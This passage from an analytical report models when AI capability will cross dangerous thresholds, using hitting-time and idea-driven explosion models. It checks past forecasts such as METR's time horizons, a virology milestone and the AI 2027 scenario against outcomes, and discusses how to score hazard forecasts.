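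ζ = e₀/q₀ + e₁/(q₀ρ) + e₂/(q₀ρ²) + …, with ρ = (1 + h)^ε,

where q₀ is the present rate of ideas and e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on are independent exponential variables with mean one. Infinite capability is impossible, so the date really marks where the model breaks down.

For illustration, Li and colleagues use a current doubling time of 4.5 months and take ε = 0.39 from a working paper on automated AI research. If each idea doubles capability, each expected wait is 76% of the one before. They stress that the results are not forecasts.

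| Effect of one idea | Mean explosion time | Middle 90% of outcomes | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rises by 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically 0 |
| Capability rises by 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Capability doubles | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Capability rises tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Many small ideas average out, while a few large ones leave the date open. Ideas of unequal size make it less predictable still.

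Li and colleagues prove that the relative uncertainty about the remaining time does not shrink as the explosion approaches, because after each idea the process looks the same as before, only faster. When each idea produces a doubling, the standard deviation is always 37% of the expected remaining time. That is 7 months out of 19 at the start, and 5.3 out of 14.5 after one doubling. These figures already assume that the observer knows every parameter exactly, so better measurement cannot reduce the uncertainty.

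The steady diffusion is even less helpful here because its relative uncertainty, σ/√(dμ), rises as the distance d shrinks. In the running example, it is 17% with three doublings to go and 30% with one. The uncertainty in months shrinks in both models, but a planner still won't be able to name the date confidently once it is near.

Li and colleagues suggest planning around the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. With doubling-sized ideas, a response that takes twelve months to prepare must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready before the explosion. METR's doubling time since 2023 is already below that, at 4.3 months. The comparison is loose, because A is the quality of AI software, while METR's figure is for the length of tasks.

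The model also helps explain why the four growth curves are so hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues consider a best case in which an observer sees each idea arrive, knows the initial rate, and only has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with a 5% chance of error. If each idea raises capability by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take 6.6 months to arrive on average, leaving ten months before the explosion. If each idea doubles capability, the observer needs nine, and on average only 1.7 months then remain.

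Uncertainty about ε makes very late dates much more likely. Using a range of estimates from the working paper, Li and colleagues find a 74% chance that research feedback is strong enough for an explosion. If it is, the median wait in a version without random timing is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of it taking more than five years. A fixed delay between finding an idea and using it rules out infinite growth. Growth in their delayed model is still extremely fast, so the delay only postpones the crossing of a finite threshold.

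A finite threshold is easier than an explosion to compare with the running example. Suppose each idea doubles the time horizon and the threshold is exactly three doublings away. With Li and colleagues' values, the third idea arrives after 10.6 months on average, with a standard deviation of 6.2 months. The diffusion reaches the threshold after 12.9 months on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 months. There is a 6% chance that all three ideas arrive within the first three months, even though the observer knows the distance to the threshold exactly. That is slightly more than the 5% that came from uncertainty about the distance.

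## How dated forecasts of AI capability have fared

Nobody can check the running example yet, because its threshold is invented and 96 hours is beyond anything METR has measured. But the same arithmetic can be tested on a level that AI systems have since passed. In March 2025, METR's first paper on time horizons gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes and put the doubling time at 212 days. An analyst could have used those two figures to forecast when the best system would reach eight hours.

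### Eight hours, seen from early 2025

A time horizon that starts at 59 minutes and doubles every 212 days takes 3.02 doublings, or 641 days, to reach eight hours. Counting from Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, the forecast date was 27 November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR added it to its chart two weeks later. Its corrected estimate is 12 hours, so AI systems passed the eight-hour mark at least 295 days earlier than forecast.

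That reading alone does not prove that Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours, because its interval started at 5.3. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings, the chance that it had is 74%, or about even if METR's curve has the same slope for every model. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take experts more than eight hours. In the raw results, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, an essay by a METR employee. The forecast was certainly too slow in any case, because in the month when it had the best systems reaching eight hours, METR's new measurements put them at about a working week, 2.3 doublings further on.

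Replacing the forecast's inputs one at a time with METR's doubling time since 2023 and its January 2026 remeasurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much each input contributed to the error.

| Forecast | Eight hours due on | Days of the miss explained |
|---|---|---|
| As made in early 2025 | 27 November 2026 | – |
| With a doubling every 131 days | 27 March 2026 | 245 |
| With a starting horizon of 60 minutes as well | 24 March 2026 | 3 |
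| Actual release of Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 47, left over as noise |

Most of the error came from the drift, or assumed average rate of progress. The starting distance was almost exactly right, at least on METR's own scale. The remaining 47 days of error correspond to 0.36 doublings, which random variation in progress or a single imprecise measurement could easily produce. This breakdown relies on hindsight, because the 131-day doubling time is based partly on models from 2025. METR's 89-day doubling time for the period since 2024 would put the crossing too early, on 18 November 2025, a few days before Anthropic released Opus 4.5 with a horizon of only five hours.

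A barrier model built in early 2025 with a fixed drift and a volatility of 0.5 would have given about a 0.3% chance of a crossing by 5 February 2026. If the analyst had allowed for uncertainty in the drift, with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings a year, the chance would have been about 4%, which is more than ten times as high but still low enough to make the crossing a bad surprise.

Revising a forecast too eagerly can also make it less accurate. In January 2026 the METR employee expected the best horizon to be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. After the result for Opus 4.6, this looked far too low, and the employee raised it to over 100 hours. The November measurement was about 40 hours, at the upper edge of the January range. Reaching 100 hours by New Year would take another 1.3 doublings in six weeks.

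The January forecast implied about 6.6 hours in early February, so the reading of 12 hours was 0.86 doublings above the forecast. Giving the two equal weight would have raised the year-end figure from 24 hours to about 32. Planned Obsolescence gave other reasons for its bigger revision, including agents that wrote a browser and a compiler. The January forecast has held up better than the revision, though the February and November measurements use different tasks.

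### A milestone that may already have passed

An error in the starting position looks different. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how language models might help people make biological weapons. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how certain AI capabilities would change that risk. They also estimated when some of these capabilities would arrive.

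One forecast milestone was for AI to match a top-performing team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI reached this or several similar milestones, which the study treated as hypothetical. But *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in science, reports that OpenAI's April 2025 model o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than 94% of expert virologists. AI may therefore have reached the milestone while people were still forecasting when it would, although outscoring 94% of individuals is not the same as matching a top team.

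A better estimate of the speed of progress would not have helped here, because no one can forecast when a system will cross a barrier it has already crossed. The forecasters needed a current test result. Doubt about whether AI already has the capability also affects the risk estimate. If 0.3% is the annual risk without the capability, someone who thinks there is an even chance that AI already has it should put the annual risk at 0.9%.

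The test may also have been the wrong threshold to forecast. How well AI answers questions about a failed experiment is easier to measure than how well it helps a beginner carry out an experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked people to predict the results of a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, which tested whether access to language models improved laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions, predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Most participants then slightly lowered their estimates of the 2028 risk. They thought the risk would be twice as high if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. AI may therefore have crossed a threshold on the written test well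 before one in the laboratory, and a forecast of when it crosses one is little help in dating the other.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

The broadest check so far is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored forecasts by AI researchers, superforecasters, company leaders, the public and Todd. Some of the results are below. FrontierMath tests difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

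| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
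| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and only company leaders overestimated it. Todd estimates that what company leaders promised within six months usually arrived in six to eighteen months.

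Todd gives two reasons for the early errors. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd underestimated gains at low scores. When a score is growing exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. After correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025, Todd forecast more accurately.

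One person scored this selection of forecasts, which includes their own, so the test is not neutral. Most of the questions also concern benchmarks and revenue, where growth has been fastest. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its quantitative predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's year of rapid change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in computing power or for AI speeding up research. The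 scenario was also meant to show the single most likely course of events, which its writers expected to come earlier than their median forecast.

Long-range forecasts have moved even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes two large surveys of AI researchers conducted a year apart. Between them, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Rewording the question without changing the definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the forecast moved between the surveys. Dates that depend so heavily on wording are a poor basis for setting any parameter of a barrier model.

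### Telling a wrong position from a wrong speed

A missed date alone does not show whether the forecaster misjudged the distance to the capability threshold or the rate of progress towards it. An analyst who thinks the threshold is six doublings away and expects two doublings a year will forecast three years, and so will one who thinks it is nine doublings away and expects three a year. Measuring capability during that period distinguishes the two forecasts, because it shows the actual rate of progress before the system reaches the threshold.

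By that test, the eight-hour forecast and the forecasts of benchmark scores were wrong mainly about the speed of progress. The current score was publicly available when each forecast was made, and the target was a number on the same scale. The *AI 2027* predictions also started from known positions, so they too were wrong mostly about speed, but in the opposite direction.

The open problem in mathematics is a different case. In December 2024, the researchers expected a wait of almost thirty years, but it took 21 months, about a seventeenth as long. Even if AI progressed twice as fast as they had assumed, they would still have overestimated the distance by a factor of more than eight. Todd, who gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. This is a mistake about where the barrier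 lies. The virology case is similar, except that the test already existed and the uncertainty was about where the present system stood relative to it.

### Splitting the uncertainty of a date

How much each error matters depends on how far away the threshold is, and a short formula shows how. Ignoring noise, the crossing time is d/μ. An error of one doubling in the distance changes it by 1/μ years, and an error of one doubling a year in the drift changes it by about d/μ² years. Random progress contributes the inverse Gaussian variance dσ²/μ³. If s is the standard deviation of the distance, v that of the drift, and the errors are independent, the variance of the crossing time is approximately

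s²/μ² + d²v²/μ⁴ + dσ²/μ³.

In the running example, μ is 2.8, s is 1.5 and σ is 0.5. The table uses v = 0.6 and gives the square root of each part, converted to months. A threshold 12 doublings away would correspond to a horizon of about 49,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of one person's work.

| Source of uncertainty | Threshold 3 doublings away | Threshold 12 doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 6.4 months | 6.4 months |
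| Drift | 2.8 months | 11.0 months |
| Random progress | 2.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Combined | 7.3 months | 13.5 months |

An error in the distance shifts the forecast by the same number of months however far away the threshold is. An error in the drift accumulates, so its effect grows in proportion to the distance. The effect of random progress grows only with the square root of the distance, because fast and slow months partly cancel out. Errors in distance and drift contribute equally at d = sμ/v, which is 7 doublings here, or two and a half years. Better tests and a more exact definition of the threshold improve the forecast most when the threshold is nearer than this, while studying the speed of progress helps more when it is farther away.

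For the eight-hour forecast, with a drift of 1.72 and an error of 0.25 doublings in the starting reading, the formula attributes 69% of the variance to drift, 27% to random progress and 4% to distance. So even in early 2025 an analyst could have worked out that a large miss would probably come from drift. Distance contributed little because the barrier was a known, fixed number of hours on METR's scale.

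The formula treats the errors as independent, but analysts often estimate the drift from the same readings that give the present position. If the latest model is overrated, the remaining distance looks too short and the trend looks too steep, and both mistakes make the forecast date too early. The formula also gives only a variance, which doesn't show that crossing dates have a long late tail and a short early one. In early 2025 the standard deviation was about nine months, so a crossing almost ten months early was only 1.1 standard deviations from the forecast. A bell curve would give that a chance of about 14%, compared with 4% from the full model.

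The value of v, 0.6, may also be too low. It is 21% of the drift, but systems progressed to eight hours 1.85 times as fast as forecast, and progress was a quarter to a third slower than *AI 2027* predicted. If 35% is a more realistic error, the drift contributes 4.5 months of uncertainty at three doublings and 18 months at twelve. A handful of forecasts from one unusual period can't establish the exact figure, but they don't support a smaller one.

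### What crossing dates can reveal

With a long enough record of dated crossings, an analyst might hope to estimate distance, drift and volatility from the dates alone. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem.

Jackson, Kreinin and Zhang (2009), in *Randomization in the first hitting time problem*, posed the version that Jaimungal and colleagues later extended: with a known drift, find the starting distances that produce the given crossing dates. The key is the Laplace transform, which for the crossing time T is the average of exp(−sT), regarded as a function of s. Set the volatility to 1 and write F(s) for this transform and G(α) for that of the starting distance. For a process that starts at distance x, the average of exp(−sT) is exp(−x(√(μ² + 2s) − μ)). Putting s = αμ + α²/2 turns the square root into μ + α, so the expression shrinks to exp(−αx). Averaging over the possible distances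 gives

G(α) = F(αμ + α²/2).

The right-hand side contains only the crossing dates and the drift, so if the drift is known, the dates completely determine the starting distribution. *The Generalized Shiryaev's Problem and Skorohod Embedding* (2011) finds such solutions for other families of crossing times.

Some targets have no solution. Jaimungal and colleagues show that with no drift and a constant hazard λ, the formula gives √(2λ) · sin(x√(2λ)), which is negative for some distances x and so cannot be a probability density. Such failures rule out a few combinations of drift and crossing dates, but many remain.

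The drift and volatility are usually unknown as well. *Mixed Hitting-Time Models* (Abbring, 2007), which deals with economic durations such as strikes and unemployment, gives an example in which progress has no randomness and only the threshold varies from case to case. The crossing time is then the threshold divided by the speed, so a suitable spread of thresholds can reproduce any distribution of crossing times.

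In the running example with a known distance to the threshold, random progress gives crossing dates with a mean of 12.9 months and a standard deviation of 2.2 months. Perfectly smooth progress towards a threshold of uncertain location gives the same distribution of dates if the distance has an inverse Gaussian distribution with a mean of 3 doublings and a standard deviation of 0.52. No number of crossing dates could therefore distinguish random progress from an uncertain threshold. However, measuring the threshold's location exactly would remove all uncertainty about the date if only the location is uncertain, and none if only progress is random.

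Abbring shows that a known difference between cases that moves the threshold by a fixed proportion can reveal whether the spread of dates comes from randomness in progress or from differences in the threshold. Suppose some thresholds are twice as far away as others. Randomness in progress would make the standard deviation for the far group √2 times as large, or 3.1 months instead of 2.2. Differences in the threshold would make it 4.4 months, because doubling the distance would double every crossing time. Abbring proves that two such groups are enough, provided the average drift is not zero and the unseen differences between thresholds are unrelated to which group a case is in.

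An analyst could also estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from the threshold by using many pairs of crossings in which both members of a pair share the same threshold. This method needs fewer assumptions. Suppose two developers progress independently toward the same threshold, whose location nobody knows. When the threshold is unusually far away, both arrive late. With the running example's uncertain distance and known drift, their arrival dates would have a correlation of about 0.9, compared with zero if the threshold were known.

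Neither kind of data is available for AI in a usable form. Rival developers do not progress independently, so their dates would be correlated even if everyone knew where the threshold was. The 24-, 48- and 96-hour levels are known distances apart, but the same systems pass all three on a single path. Abbring and Salimans (2021) provide a computational method for fitting these models and test it on records of many labor strikes. There is no comparable collection of records of AI systems crossing capability thresholds.

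The dates of crossings are also uncertain. On METR's central estimates, models crossed the eight-hour level during the 73 days between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, or earlier inside Anthropic. Statisticians can handle such gaps, and cases where the crossing has not happened yet, if the reason for the missing information is unrelated to the crossing. For AI it often is related, because the most capable models tend to exceed what METR's tests can measure, so the dates of the highest crossings are the hardest to determine.

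AI forecasters have one advantage over researchers who study strikes. METR publishes measurements of AI capability before the threshold is reached, while nobody measures the remaining disagreement between managers and workers each month. METR's measurements give direct evidence of how fast capability grows and how volatile that growth is, which is most of what the crossing dates leave undetermined. However, they give no evidence about what level of capability is dangerous.

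### Scoring a hazard forecast

A single quarter's outcome cannot show whether a forecast of a 30% chance of a crossing was right. A fair score has to reward forecasters for stating the probability they believe, and the logarithmic score does this. For each period, the forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the true chance of a crossing is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. Overstating the chance to look prudent, or understating it to look calm, therefore lowers the score on average.

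For a hazard h(t) that runs until a crossing at time T, the scores of all the small periods add up to

log h(T) − ∫ h(t) dt, with the integral running from 0 to T.

The first term of the score rewards a high forecast hazard at the moment of crossing, and the integral subtracts the hazard forecast over the time observed. If observation ends before any crossing, only the integral counts. A forecaster who always gives a high hazard therefore loses points every month, while one who never warns takes the whole penalty when a crossing occurs.

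The table gives the probability that each of the two versions of the running example assigned to a crossing in each period. These probabilities show how much a single crossing could help decide between the versions.

| Months after February 2026 | Distance known | Distance uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | practically 0 | 5% |
| 3–6 | 0.0004% | 9% |
| 6–9 | 2.3% | 14% |
| 9–12 | 36% | 17% |
| 12–15 | 46% | 17% |
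| 15–18 | 14% | 15% |
| Later | 2% | 23% |

A single crossing can rarely distinguish between two forecasts that both allowed for it. Suppose someone gives the two versions equal credence and the crossing then comes between months 12 and 15, the period that most favours the known-distance version. The odds in favour of that version rise to only 2.7 to 1, or 73%. If it were true, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about five independent crossings on average, and AI does not provide independent crossings. A single crossing can still discredit a forecast that nearly ruled it out. One in the second quarter would count against the known-distance version by more than 20,000 to 1.

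Periods without a crossing provide even less information when the predicted risk is low. If one analyst puts the quarterly risk at 2% and another at 5%, each quarter without a crossing shifts the odds toward the first estimate by a factor of only 1.03. It would take 96 such quarters, or 24 years, to reach odds of 20 to 1, and by then neither estimate would still apply.

In other areas of forecasting, scores are slow to show which forecasters are better, even when there are many questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on the Metaculus platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large 93.5% of the time. In late 2024, a lead of 8.9 points over a whole season was not statistically significant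 either.

A calibration check can extract a little more information from a short record. If a hazard forecast is right, the total hazard accumulated up to the crossing follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one, whatever the hazard's shape, so values from forecasts for quite different thresholds can be averaged together. The eight-hour forecast with an uncertain drift had accumulated a hazard of only 0.036 when Opus 4.6 appeared. One such value may be bad luck, but several in a row would show that the forecaster's hazards are too low. Todd's list suggests the same bias, although most of its forecasts are single numbers without the probabilities needed for this calculation.

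Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses and suggest forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. In the running example, forecasters could give a full probability distribution each quarter for the best time horizon at the next measurement, along with hazards for horizons of 24, 48 and 96 hours. Scoring the horizon forecasts several times a year would soon reveal whether the assumed speed of progress was wrong. Testing the conversion from hours to danger would also require questions about outcomes outside the benchmark, such as whether novices with AI help succeed at a given laboratory task in a controlled trial.
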